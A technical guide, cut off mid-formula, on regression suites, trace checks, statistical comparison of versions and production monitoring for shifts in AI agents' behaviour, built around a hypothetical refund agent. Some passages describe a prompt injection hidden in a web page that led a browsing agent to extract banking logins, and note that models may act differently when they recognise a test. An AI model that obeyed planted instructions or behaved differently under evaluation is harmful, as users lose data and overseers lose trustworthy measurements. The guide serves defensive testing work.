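# Regression Testing and Production Monitoring for Behaviour Shifts in Deployed AI Agents

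## What can change in a deployed agent's behaviour, and why jailbreak testing misses it

An AI agent is a language model combined with instructions, tools and control code, which takes a series of actions to complete a task. It can look up an order, refund it and send an email about it, whereas a chatbot only writes an answer. Developers test an agent before release, but its behaviour can change afterwards if the supplier replaces the model, someone edits the instructions, or customers begin to ask for different things. To notice such changes, developers can use regression testing, which reruns a fixed set of tests after every change to see whether acceptable behaviour has become worse. They can also use production monitoring, which records and measures what the agent does with real users.

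Agents increasingly have tools with direct effects, so an unnoticed change in their behaviour can do more harm. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of agents' tools that edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Agents, traces and action distributions

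A hypothetical online shop runs a customer-support agent that can search the help pages, read a customer's orders, issue refunds and send email. An outside provider supplies the model. The shop wrote the agent's instructions, which allow refunds of up to $100 for goods that arrive damaged. It also wrote the control code, which passes messages to the model and carries out the tool calls it requests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this code a harness and treats the agent as the harness and model working together. Editing the harness therefore changes the agent, even when the model stays the same.

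A trace is the ordered record of one run: its inputs, tool calls, tool results and final answer. When a customer writes that a mug arrived broken, the trace might hold her message, an order lookup, an $18 refund, a confirmation email and a closing reply. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that many failures are visible only in the trace. For example, if the agent paid the refund without looking up the order, the customer would still get the same reply. A trace can also miss a failure, since the agent may write that a refund is on its way when the payment failed. Anthropic's guide therefore separates the trace from the outcome, which is the final state of the database.

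One trace is weak evidence of how an agent usually behaves, because a second run of the same request can take another path. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose running a task many times under fixed settings and estimating the probability of each response as its share of the runs. Counting actions in the same way gives the action distribution, which is how often the agent takes each kind of action, overall or in a given context. If 200 runs of the mug complaint end in 150 refunds, 40 emails asking for a photograph and 10 refusals, the estimates are 75%, 20% and 5%. Rare actions will probably be missing, because an action the agent takes once in 5,000 runs has only about a 4% chance of appearing in 200.

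Which behaviour changes a test detects depends on what it counts as the same action. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting behaviour changes caused by stored memory, compares actions by the tool chosen, the arguments passed to it, and the structure of the sequence of calls. A refund of $180 instead of $18 uses the same tool with a different argument. Paying a refund before reading the order, instead of after, uses the same tools in a different sequence. A log that records only how many times each tool was called would miss both changes.

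### Policy shift, traffic shift and environment shift

The overall rate of an action depends on which contexts reach the agent and on what the agent does in each. Writing $a$ for an action and $c$ for a context (here, the kind of request and the facts of the case):

$$P(a) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,P(a \mid c)$$

Suppose 20% of the shop's requests concern damaged goods, and the agent refunds 60% of those and 5% of everything else. The overall refund rate is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 16%. If a courier starts dropping parcels and damage claims double to 40% of requests, the rate rises to 27%, though the agent treats each kind of request exactly as before. This is a traffic shift, a change in $P(c)$. The rate would also have reached 27% if the mix of requests had stayed the same and the agent had begun refunding 18.75% of the other requests. That is a policy shift, a change in $P(a \mid c)$. ("Policy"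 here means the rule by which an agent chooses actions, not the shop's refund terms.) The shop should respond to the traffic shift by complaining to its courier, and to the policy shift by repairing its agent.

A steady overall refund rate can also hide a change in the agent's behaviour. If damage claims fell to 10% of requests while the agent began refunding 11% of everything else, the total would stay at about 16%. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies the same split to predictive models whose accuracy has fallen. It compares the old and new relation between input and outcome over one common set of inputs, and separately compares the old and new inputs while holding that relation fixed. Separating the two changes in live data takes more care because they usually happen together.

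An environment shift is a change in the tools, data or services the agent works with. Suppose the warehouse starts marking late parcels "closed" instead of "in transit". Customers ask the same questions and nobody has changed the agent, but it reads "closed" as "delivered" and stops refunding lost parcels. In the formula, this looks like a policy shift if the shop records context as what really happened to the parcel, and like a traffic shift if it records context as what the order lookup returned.

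Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this ambiguity by using separate terms for the parts of the world. They split one step of interaction into the starting state, what the agent observes, the action it takes, how the world responds, and the reward. Their "policy-implementation shift" is narrower than policy shift here because it leaves out retraining. They also show that two changes can cancel out in the data. In their example, an agent starts on the left side of a room 70% of the time, with a camera that shows the true side. Later it starts on the left 30% of the time, with a mirrored camera, so "left" still appears in 70% of the images. Wibowo and colleagues leave open the problem of inferring the source of a shift from such data, which is a good reason for a shop to keep a dated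 record of every change to its tools.

| Cause | Example in the support agent | Usual kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The provider serves a newer model under the old name | Policy |
| Edited instruction | The shop adds a line asking for shorter replies | Policy |
| Stored memory | The agent keeps a note that a late parcel earned a refund | Policy |
| Changed tool or data | The order lookup returns a new status word | Environment |
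| New users | The shop opens in another country | Traffic |

These kinds of change overlap somewhat. For example, a new description of the refund tool can cause a policy shift by changing when the agent uses it, even if the tool works as before.

Some of these causes lie outside the shop's control. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but only two published a central list of which dated version each general name currently pointed to. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name, in long conversations with a simulated user who voiced delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between the two tests. The model name ended in "latest", a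 sign that OpenAI might change the model behind it. The result is evidence that behaviour under a fixed name can change a great deal, but the test involved no tools, so it is only indirect evidence about refunds.

Changing one line of an agent's instructions can make it perform worse. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line telling Claude Code, its programming agent, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company removed the line four days after shipping it.

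*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examined how traffic varies, using English prompts from a public collection of about a million real chatbot queries. On a similarity score where values near 0 mean a large difference, prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and prompts from different regions averaged 0.05. Seegmiller and Preum then trained small models on one group's prompts and compared them with models trained on the target group's own prompts. The mismatched models lost 73% of the comparisons. The prompts date from 2023 and 2024, and a large general model may cope far better than these small ones did, so the finding to carry over is that traffic changes, particularly between regions.

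### Sudden, slow and conditional changes

Behaviour shifts also differ in timing. In a sudden regression, the support agent starts paying refunds the morning after a model update without reading the order first. In slow drift, the agent saves a note each time it makes an exception and treats those notes as precedent in later runs, so its refund rate for late parcels climbs from 10% to 20% over two months. Trigger-dependent behaviour appears only under a particular condition. For example, the agent might skip the order check only when a customer returns to a conversation after an hour away.

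There is evidence for all three, but its quality varies. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper treats this as a hint of a silent infrastructure change, but a single failure in a small manual study could be ordinary variation between runs. For slow drift, *Agent Drift* (2026) reports a median of 73 interactions before the change becomes detectable, but this figure comes from a simulation and should not be taken as a rate for real deployments. Drift can also happen within one long run. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines its onset as the step from which the run no longer follows any acceptable way of doing the task. It notes that the agent may return to the task for a few steps and then leave it again, so checking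 only the last step of a run could miss the drift.

The best documented trigger of a behaviour shift was a bug in Claude Code. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. The harness instead cleared it on every later turn as well, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

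Sometimes outsiders can only guess what caused a change in behaviour. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), which asked several chatbots the same questions every day, found that Claude Sonnet 5's answers changed on exactly the days when it gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January. A different version of the model may have been answering on those days.

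Real cases mix these patterns. The idle-session bug, the shortened replies and a lower default setting for reasoning effort affected different users on different dates, and together they looked like a vague general decline. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had moved from researching first towards editing first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic did not confirm every claim in her audit, but she was right to measure the change in the action distribution.

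### What a jailbreak test measures

Many developers rely on red-teaming before release, in which people, sometimes helped by other models, search for ways to make a system fail. Most often they look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break a rule it normally keeps. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the parts of such a test: a set of harmful requests, ways of disguising or rewording them, a target system in one configuration, and a judge who decides whether each reply counts as a success for the attacker. The usual result is the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that succeed. The paper shows that the team determines what this rate estimates by choosing what counts as undesirable, which harmful requests to draw on, and under what conditions to attack.

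Suppose a red team makes 500 attempts to get the support agent to refund an order that does not exist or reveal a stranger's address, and all of them fail. In the formula's terms, the team drew its contexts from a list of attacks, which is a poor sample of $P(c)$ for a shop where most people ask where their parcel is. An agent can also do harm when handling ordinary requests like these, with no attacker involved. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, reworded ordinary computer tasks while keeping them harmless and realistic. In one, a user asked for an account with limited privileges, and the agent turned on password logins for the whole system. For one model, the search found harmful behaviour from up to 72.5% of its starting points. Because the search keeps refining each wording to elicit harm, this figure does not measure how often ordinary users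 would meet such behaviour.

The judge in a jailbreak test also looks only for listed violations. If the support agent began asking every customer for a photograph, or sent three emails where one would do, neither change would be a listed violation and the agent would still pass. The team also attacked only one configuration, so the result does not carry over to next month's model or to an edited instruction. If no attempt included an hour's pause, the test could not have exposed a fault that appears only after one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, especially when the team had little access or time.

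Red-teaming can find problems that regression tests and monitors are poorly suited to catch. A skilled attacker adapts to the system and looks for its worst case, which may be unlike anything in past traffic. Srikumar and Nguyen describe instructions hidden in a web page that sent Perplexity's Comet, a browsing agent, to a user's banking site to extract login details. Replaying earlier customers' requests would not include such a page, and a monitor could record the attack only after someone had tried it. A shop whose agent can issue refunds needs red-teaming as well as regression tests and monitoring.

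### The regression suite and the production monitor

A regression suite runs the agent on controlled inputs before release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of core tasks and past failures whenever the model, prompts, search ranking or main documents change. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) adds new or altered tools to the changes that should trigger a rerun. Testers compare the results with earlier runs to find newly broken constraints, and do not require identical text.

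Its particular strength is that two versions can receive the same request. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems safely, defines a simple measure on that basis:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_x\left[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ produces for request $x$, such as answering, refusing or acting. If the old and new support agents produce different types of outcome on 12 of 400 requests, $D$ is 3%. Those 12 need inspection, and some may be improvements. $D$ would not detect a refund that grew from $18 to $180, since both count as a refund. It also has to be compared with the variation expected by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeat runs of a single model version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, so chance alone could explain a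 $D$ of 3%.

A single failing test is therefore too noisy to act on, but the pass rate for the whole suite can hide a fault that affects only a small part of it. *CASPER* (2026), a method for deciding which tests to rerun first, follows earlier research in reporting results by slice. A slice is a subset of cases that share a property, such as refund requests in German.

The suite also has limits. It measures $P(a \mid c)$ only for contexts that someone thought to include, and a model may recognise the artificial inputs as a test and act differently, a tendency known as evaluation awareness. The suite can also miss changes in what live tools return. *Chronicle* (2026), a system that turns recorded agent failures into tests, replays stored tool results because the outside data will have changed since the incident. This makes the test repeatable, but the warehouse's new status word would never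 reach the agent under test.

After release, a production monitor works on real inputs, including the actual mix of customers, the live order system and combinations of circumstances that nobody wrote down, such as a complaint resumed after lunch. It can't compare versions, because each request arrives once and only one version handles it, so nobody knows what last month's agent would have done. Anthropic's guide points out that there is usually no correct answer to grade against either. By the time a signal appears, the problem has reached users. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. They still defend monitoring, arguing that restrictions built in advance work only against failures that someone predicted.

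## Building the regression suite

The shop's developers start by listing the behaviours that must hold in every version. The support agent must read the order before paying a refund, never refund more than $100, never show one customer's address to another, and hand a case to a person when the rules don't cover it. Each entry has to be concrete enough that someone reading a trace could tell whether the agent complied, so "be careful with refunds" is too vague.

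Huo and colleagues recommend that people who know the business first review a sample of traces, because failures that are common in a programming agent may be rare in a retail agent. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests addressed requirements such as security, privacy and performance. A team that writes tests from habit will probably check that the agent finishes its tasks but do little to test for things it must never do.

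### Collecting cases

Most cases should be ordinary tasks. Red Hat's guide *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) gives a sample file for a customer-support agent. Each entry holds a query, the tools the agent should call, and words the reply should contain. A question about returning electronics should lead to a search of the help pages. "Hello" should lead to no tool call, since an update could make an agent run a web search for every greeting. Ordinary cases show whether the agent still does its job, and sampling them from past conversations gives a more realistic mix than inventing them. They are a poor test for rare harm, because nearly every version will pass most of them.

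Past incidents are better evidence of what can go wrong because they are real failures. But they cover only failures that have already happened, and each supplies a single input. If the agent once refunded an order in the wrong currency, the shop should add test cases with other currencies and amounts.

Boundary cases test whether the agent asks or stops when it should. For example, if a customer with two recent orders writes "it arrived broken", the agent should ask which one. Each boundary case needs a similar case in which the agent should go ahead, such as a $100 claim that it should pay alongside a $101 claim that it should pass to a person. Otherwise, an agent that refused everyone would score perfectly.

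The last source is a task with a forbidden shortcut. Suppose a customer wants $140 back and the refund tool accepts any payment up to $100. The agent could please the customer by getting around the limit with two $70 payments. An ordinary task gives the agent no reason to try this, so someone has to write a case where breaking the rule would complete the task. These cases take the most imagination to write and are also the most likely to look artificial to a model that can recognise a test.

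Huo and colleagues found no accepted way to measure whether a suite of agent tests is adequate. They reported that teams rely on their own judgement about unusual cases and tolerable failure rates.

### Fixing the environment

If the order database changes between two runs, a difference in behaviour may not be caused by the agent. The shop needs a test database that it resets to the same known orders before every run, a payment service that moves no money, and a fixed starting state for the agent's stored notes. It should also hold the clock at a fixed date and time, although separate tests must then vary the date to find behaviour that depends on it.

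What else to hold fixed depends on the change being tested. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* describes replacing the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared responses. This makes tests fast and repeatable, and works well for testing the control code. Red Hat advises against using a mock to test which tool the agent will choose, because the mock removes that decision. In its guide, tests with a mocked model run on every code change, and tests with the live model run each night, when the extra time and cost matter less.

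Record-and-replay lies between these two. *Chronicle* records a run at its boundaries, the points where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. For each crossing, it saves the input, the output, and details such as the model version and sampling settings, after removing secrets. In full replay, every output comes from the record and no model runs, so the test covers only the code between the boundaries. In "cut-point replay", the developer chooses some crossings to run live with new code, while the record supplies the outputs for the rest.

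One of *Chronicle*'s test incidents would be a useful test case for the shop. An agent put the order number where the refund amount should go, so order 4512 could have led to a refund of $4,512. The fix is a refund cap inside the refund tool. The test replays the first model call from the record, which reproduces the wrong amount every time. It then runs the refund tool with its new cap and the final model call live. The test passes if the cap blocks the payment. If the test also replayed the refund tool's recorded result, it would return the bad payment whether or not the cap existed.

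The benchmark has six such incidents, including a payment in the wrong currency, an email to too many people and a deleted production file. In all six, the cut-point test failed on the faulty tool and passed on the repaired tool and a harmless edit. Tests that took every output from the record failed on all three versions.

These results show that the mechanism works on small examples in which the same people wrote the incidents, repairs and checks. The benchmark also replaced the real model with fixed functions, even for the "live" model calls, so it did not measure how well replay works when a model's output varies. The shop's refund test shows that the cap would stop a bad request, but not whether a new model would still make one. To find that out, the shop would have to run the first model call live many times.

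*Chronicle* stops with an error if the agent reaches a recorded boundary more or fewer times than in the recording. It does not detect when the same steps occur in a different order, so a rule about order needs a separate check.

### Writing checks on the trace

A check turns a listed behaviour into something a program can decide.

| Check | Rule for the support agent | Fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
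| Required call | Look up the order in every damage claim | Trusting the customer's account of the price |
| Forbidden call | Make no refund when the customer only asks a question | An unrequested payment |
| Order | Look up the order before refunding it | Paying first and checking later |
| Arguments | Refund no more than the customer paid | $180 instead of $18 |
| Number of steps | Make at most 12 tool calls | Repeating one search in a loop |
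| Side effects | Leave one matching refund in the payment records | A double refund after a retry |

*AgenTest* (2026), a system that derives tests from business rules, separates obligations, prohibitions and ordering constraints. An agent breaks an obligation if the triggering event occurs and the agent has not taken the required action by a stated point. A permission creates no such obligation. For example, the shop's agent may refund up to $100, so a check that fails whenever the agent asks for a photograph first wrongly treats that permission as a duty.

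Some rules, such as a $100 refund limit, can be checked at a single step, while others, such as "one refund per order", require the full trace. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) uses both types and reports the first step that broke a rule, which is useful because later errors often follow from an earlier one.

The suite also needs to check the agent's reply. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) includes grounding tests, which check whether the tools' output supports the answer. If the support agent promises delivery on Tuesday, that date should appear in the courier's record. Red Hat adds that an agent may write that it can't do something and call the tool anyway, so a test of a forbidden action has to check both the reply and the tool calls.

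Because runs vary, Red Hat repeats each query eight times by default and passes the agent if, for example, at least 85% of runs choose the correct tool, which means seven of the eight. An agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time would fail this test about one time in five, so the number of runs matters as well as the threshold. A percentage threshold is also wrong for the most serious rules, because an agent that sends an address to a stranger in even one of eight runs should fail.

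### Metamorphic tests

Some requests have no single correct result. If a $60 lamp arrives with a scratched base, a refund of $10 might be reasonable and so might $20. A metamorphic test avoids this problem by checking whether the results of two runs have the expected relation to each other. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the method to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, and illustrates it with squaring. A number and its negative must have the same square, and a tester can check this without knowing what the square is.

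For agents, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the system's final state. For example, two descriptions of the same task should lead to the same booked meeting, whatever steps the agent took and however it phrased its reply.

The shop could send the lamp complaint once politely and once angrily and require the same refund. It could then change the complaint to say the base is snapped in two and require a refund at least as large as before. Neither test establishes the right amount. Since the agent may offer $10 on one run and $20 on the next for identical messages, the shop should compare several runs of each version.

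An agent that refunded nobody would satisfy both relations. Metamorphic tests therefore have to sit alongside cases with known outcomes.

### Recording the baseline and its versions

The shop next runs the accepted version of the agent through the whole suite and stores the results as its baseline. *AgentAssay* (2026) criticises existing evaluation tools for measuring quality at one moment without formally comparing versions. The shop should keep the traces as well as the scores, so that it can apply a new check written in March to the agent's behaviour in January.

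The baseline should be stored with a record of everything that could change the agent's behaviour: the dated model name, sampling settings, instructions, tool descriptions, control code, help pages and stored memory. The test database and the checks need version numbers too.

An early study shows why the model and its instructions should be recorded together. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family on labelling comments as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts. On one set of comments, an update lowered accuracy by almost 10 percentage points with the simplest prompt and raised it by about 4 with a prompt that included examples. Those models are long out of date, but a team that tests a new model only with the old instructions still risks blaming the model when the problem is that the instructions don't suit it.

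Replacing the baseline after every release can hide a gradual decline. If the shop tolerates a two-point fall each time, the score could drop ten points over five releases without one failed comparison. Keeping the oldest accepted baseline as a second reference would expose the decline.

### Reading results by slice

Ma and colleagues also argued for judging regressions by slice. Across the updates they studied, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Of the updates that improved overall accuracy, 87.9% got at least one previously correct prediction wrong. Rejecting any release with a newly failing case would have blocked most of these improvements.

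The overall score has the opposite weakness. In a set of GitHub discussions, 42.5% were toxic, but toxic discussions accounted for 90% of the regressions. A moderator relying on average accuracy could have missed that the model was getting worse on the toxic discussions, which mattered most. Ma and colleagues proposed failing a test when a slice's score falls past a set threshold.

Suppose the shop has 400 cases, of which 20 are refund requests in German. The old agent passes 360 cases and the new one 368, so the pass rate rises from 90% to 92%. But passes among the German requests fall from 18 to 11. The new version fails almost half of them, which is visible only when that slice is scored separately.

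The shop can form slices from labels it already has, such as language, task type and refund size. *CASPER* forms them automatically. Its developers used a programming agent and SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 software problems from 12 open-source projects. They computed ten measures of behaviour from the old version's logs, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how often the agent returned to one file. A search procedure then grouped problems into slices where the agent had behaved similarly and had either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. After a change, *CASPER* runs one to four problems from each slice on the new version and ranks the slices by how likely the agent is to have got worse on them.

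| Change | Overall pass rate | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 | 56.4% to 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% to 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Revised submission instructions | 56.4% to 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for commands | 37.8% to 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Even with the command format, which raised the pass rate by almost 25 points, performance declined in a fifth of the slices. But the counts probably overstate the damage, because the study treated any rise in failures as a regression and some slices had only five problems. The search also favoured slices with uniform results, so the old version had solved every problem in many of them. Those slices could only stay level or get worse, so ordinary variation between runs would make some of them count as regressions.

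*CASPER*'s ranking beat a random order by 8% to 49% on a score for how early the regressed slices are found. Random order is a weak baseline, and the ten measures are specific to programming. A team with a few hundred cases would do better to run all of the cases and group the results by its own labels.

### Testing the suite with known faults

A suite that passes every version may be too weak to detect faults. Developers can check this with mutation testing, which involves deliberately adding faults to copies of the agent and rerunning the tests. The mutation score is the fraction of these faults that the suite catches, excluding any that no test could detect.

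Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied mutation testing to ten systems in which agents pass work to one another. They made 1,084 altered copies, each with one fault drawn from 14 types, such as a missing handoff, a tool that returns errors, a removed restriction or deleted instructions. They ran each test three times and took the majority result, using 29,601 agent runs in all.

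They compared three modest suites that imitate common practice:

| Suite | Faults that changed tool use or handoffs | Faults that led to a forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick checks near the entry point | 72% | 56% |
| Task success, with one or two tests per agent | 56% | 50% |
| Random tenth of the possible tests | 49% | 40% |

In a system for airline customers, one fault let the agent that answers general questions change seats, which it was not allowed to do. The agent only sometimes used the seat tool without being asked, so a suite of ordinary questions could easily miss the fault. The reliable test was to ask that agent to change a seat. A fourth suite, which directly probed every restriction, caught all the faults, but it was bound to do so because the study counted only faults that such probes could detect.

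The modest suites did worst when a fault deleted a restriction, catching 19–28% of cases. In this set-up the tool stayed unusable even without the restriction, which helps explain the low figure. More worrying for the shop, the suites caught only 27–38% of cases where an agent's instructions were deleted. All the agents ran on one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the suites were simplified versions of real ones, so the ranking of faults is likely to carry over better than the percentages.

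*Chronicle* tried the same method on its six repaired tools. Of 192 altered versions, the cut-point tests caught 51 and the tests that ran nothing live caught none. No test built from the six recordings could have caught 110 of the others. For instance, changing "more than" to "at least" in a spending limit makes no difference when the recorded amount is far above the limit. The shop's pair of claims at $100 and $101 would expose that fault.

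The shop should also make harmless changes and count false alarms. Gupta ran his checks on 30 traces with planted faults and 25 correct ones, and they classified all 55 correctly. He presents this result as evidence about the coverage of the suite he wrote and makes no claim about accuracy in production.

### How suites lose their value

The most common problem is probably that test cases go out of date. If the shop raises its refund limit to $150, an agent that behaves correctly will fail the $101 case, and staff who see such failures every week learn to ignore them. Red Hat recommends making the agent's author responsible for the cases and reviewing them whenever tools, instructions or models change. If an agent gains new tools every week, Red Hat's guide suggests waiting until the design settles before writing test cases, because they would go out of date too quickly to be useful.

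Test cases can also end up in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems and their accepted fixes from public projects, so a newer model may have seen some of the answers. A shop that publishes its suite runs the same risk. Its developers can cause a similar problem by adjusting the agent's instructions until the familiar cases pass. To check for this, the shop can write new cases of equal difficulty with different names and amounts. If the agent passes 95% of the old cases and 80% of the new ones, the old score partly reflects familiarity with those cases.

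Some checks, such as whether a reply was misleading, need a person or a second model as judge. Model judges make mistakes. *AgenTest* requires its judge to support each verdict with quotations, looks for them in the trace, and leaves the case undecided if they aren't there. This catches invented evidence, but a judge can quote accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion, so people should also grade a sample. A new version of the judge can change verdicts in ways that look like a change in the agent. To check for this, run the new version on the stored baseline traces and compare its verdicts with the old ones. Any differences come from the judge, since the agent's behaviour in those traces is fixed.

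Finally, a check can be so strict that it rejects good work. A test that demands exactly an order lookup, a refund and an email will fail an agent that sensibly reads the returns policy first. The test should require only that the lookup comes before the refund. Developers can find overly strict checks by running them on varied traces that experienced staff have already approved. As a rough guide, Red Hat considers thresholds too strict once false failures exceed about 5%.

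## Deciding whether two versions really differ

Suppose the shop's old agent passed 93% of its tests and the new one passed 90%. The new version may be worse, or it may have had an unlucky run. The shop needs to know which before it delays a release or starts looking for a fault.

### Why one run of each test is not enough

A language model writes in small units of text called tokens, and it usually picks each one at random from a set of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. Each token affects all the later ones, so a different token early in a run can lead the agent to take different steps.

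Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much programming agents' scores vary between identical runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran twelve combinations of model, control code and temperature ten times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all. Although nothing changed between repetitions, each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points. A three-point fall between two single runs could therefore easily be noise. The agents used open models weaker than today's leaders, so the exact range may not carry over.

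Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always choose the most likely token, but the scores still varied. Two runs of one model at temperature zero started with the same 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem. The setting can also change how well the agent performs. One model's pass rate was 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. The shop should therefore test at the temperature its customers will get, as Miller (2024) also advises in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

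The remaining variation comes partly from the provider's servers. A server processes several customers' requests in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, $(a+b)+c$ can differ very slightly from $a+(b+c)$. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that such a difference can swap the ranking of the two most likely tokens. Fixing the random seed doesn't help because the seed controls the random draw, not the arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes server software that gives identical output regardless of the batch, but a shop that rents its model can't install it on the provider's servers.

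This numerical noise matters most for tokens with intermediate probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a significant effect on tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and almost none on tokens near 0 or 1, so an agent's decisions on borderline refunds will probably vary more than its decisions on obvious ones.

Tools also add variation when search results change or a service times out. Resetting the environment removes much but not all of this variation. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, restores the same starting state before every run, but one model's score on one task still ranged from 0 to 0.679.

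A significance test on two single scores can still give a significant result when the systems are identical. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment by Reimers and Gurevych, who compared one score from each of two identical systems. Up to 26% of the comparisons looked significant, although the threshold was meant to limit such false positives to 5%.

### How many runs a comparison needs

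The shop has to choose three numbers before testing. The first is the smallest drop in performance worth detecting, which depends on what a failure costs the shop. The second is the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of raising an alarm when the agent has not become worse. The third is power, which is the chance of raising an alarm when the agent's performance has fallen by that smallest drop.

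Suppose the shop wants to notice a fall from 93% to 83%, with 5% false alarms and 90% power. It is looking only for a fall, so the test is one-sided. Write $p_0$ for the old pass rate and $p_1$ for the lower one. If the shop knows the old rate exactly, it needs

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

runs of the new version. Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, the point on a standard bell curve with 5% of the area above it, and $z_\beta$ is 1.282, the point with 10% above it. The calculation is (1.645 × 0.255 + 1.282 × 0.376) / 0.10, or 9.01, and its square rounds up to 82 runs.

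The shop would raise an alarm if 10 or more of the 82 runs failed. An unchanged agent fails about 6 on average, and an agent whose success rate has dropped to 83% fails about 14. Because failures come in whole numbers, the test misses its targets slightly, with a 6% false alarm rate and 91% power.

Usually the shop doesn't know the old rate exactly and has to estimate it from runs too. *AgentAssay* gives this formula for the number of runs of each version:

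$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

The result is 177 runs per version, or about 180. (A variant in the paper's appendix gives 181.) The total is about 360 runs instead of 82 because the old version's score now has its own random error. An observed fall could mean that the old version scored high by chance, so both scores have to be more precise.

A large stored baseline makes up most of the difference. With 1,000 earlier runs of the old version, about 90 runs of the new one are enough if the tests and environment haven't changed. The first formula also suits a fixed requirement, such as a contractual pass rate of 93%.

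| Fall from 93% to | Runs if the old rate is known | Runs per version if both are estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 25 | 57 |
| 83% | 82 | 177 |
| 88% | 280 | 585 |
| 91% | 1,547 | 3,148 |

Small changes take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for a typical agent in their study, detecting a two-point difference takes about 9 passes through all 500 problems for each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

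### Comparing versions on the same tasks

The formula for two estimated rates assumes that each version gets its own separate sample of tasks. If both versions attempt the same tasks, the shop can compare them task by task, and differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Suppose each version attempts the same 400 cases once:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 352 | 20 |
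| **Old version fails** | 8 | 20 |

The old version passes 372 cases, or 93%, and the new one passes 360, or 90%. If the shop treats these results as two separate samples, the chance of a fall at least this large if nothing had changed (the one-sided p-value) is about 6%. This is above the 5% level, so the shop would not raise an alarm.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses the exact McNemar test to compare results on the same items. The test considers only the cases where the two versions disagree. There are 28 here, of which the old version passed 20 and the new one passed 8. Two runs of an unchanged agent would also disagree sometimes, but each would be equally likely to be the one that passed. If the agent were unchanged, a split at least this uneven in the old version's favour would have a probability of 1.8%, so the shop now has good evidence of a fall in the pass rate.

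Miller expresses the saving as a change in variance, the square of the typical random error:

$$V_{\text{paired}} = \frac{d_0^2+d_1^2-2r\,d_0 d_1}{n}$$

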